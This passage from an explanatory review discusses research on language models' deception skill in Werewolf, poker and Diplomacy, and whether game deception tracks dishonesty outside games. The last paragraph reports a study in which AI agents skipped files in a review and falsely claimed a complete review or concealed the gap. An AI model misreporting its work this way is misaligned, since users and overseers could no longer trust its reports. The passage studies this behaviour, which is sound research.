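The best Werewolf player lost money at poker. It lost 65% of its matches against GPT-5 mini, which finished last in both games. Among these eight models, the Werewolf ranking has a rank correlation of 0.62 with the chess ranking and only 0.21 with the poker ranking (1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship), even though poker involves bluffing and chess has no secrets or talk. Eight models are too few to be sure that either correlation differs from zero, but the results don't support the idea of a general talent for deception.

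Poker also tests more than deception. Gemini 3 Pro Preview voluntarily put money into 55% of hands, compared with 96% for GPT-5.2. When it held the big blind and its opponent raised, it folded 44% and raised again only 6% of the time, while GPT-5.2 folded 8% and raised again 35%. Gemini probably lost money mostly because it was too cautious. Bluffing in poker also takes only a bet, whereas a werewolf has to keep its story consistent for several days. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues conclude that each game tests a different part of strategic skill.

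A more direct test would compare how well models deceive in a game with how dishonest they are outside it. *Lies We Can See* compares 12 models' win rates as impostors with their MASK scores, but with so few models, only a strong relationship would be detectable.

Results with people are rarer than results between models. *Hidden in Plain Text* (2026) measures models' deception in social deduction games against human baselines, which can show how their skill compares with people's but not whether they would use it on a user. In Diplomacy, CICERO outscored the people it played with, although they took up its suggestions only half as often as one another's. A model that wins against credulous villagers played by other language models may convince few people.

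Models also mislead users outside games, when they have no secret role or opponent. Casey and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Smyth and colleagues in which agents had to review a set of files. The agents skipped some files in most runs, and in most of those they falsely claimed a complete review or concealed the gap. A Werewolf tournament doesn't test for this, because no player has to report honestly on its own work.
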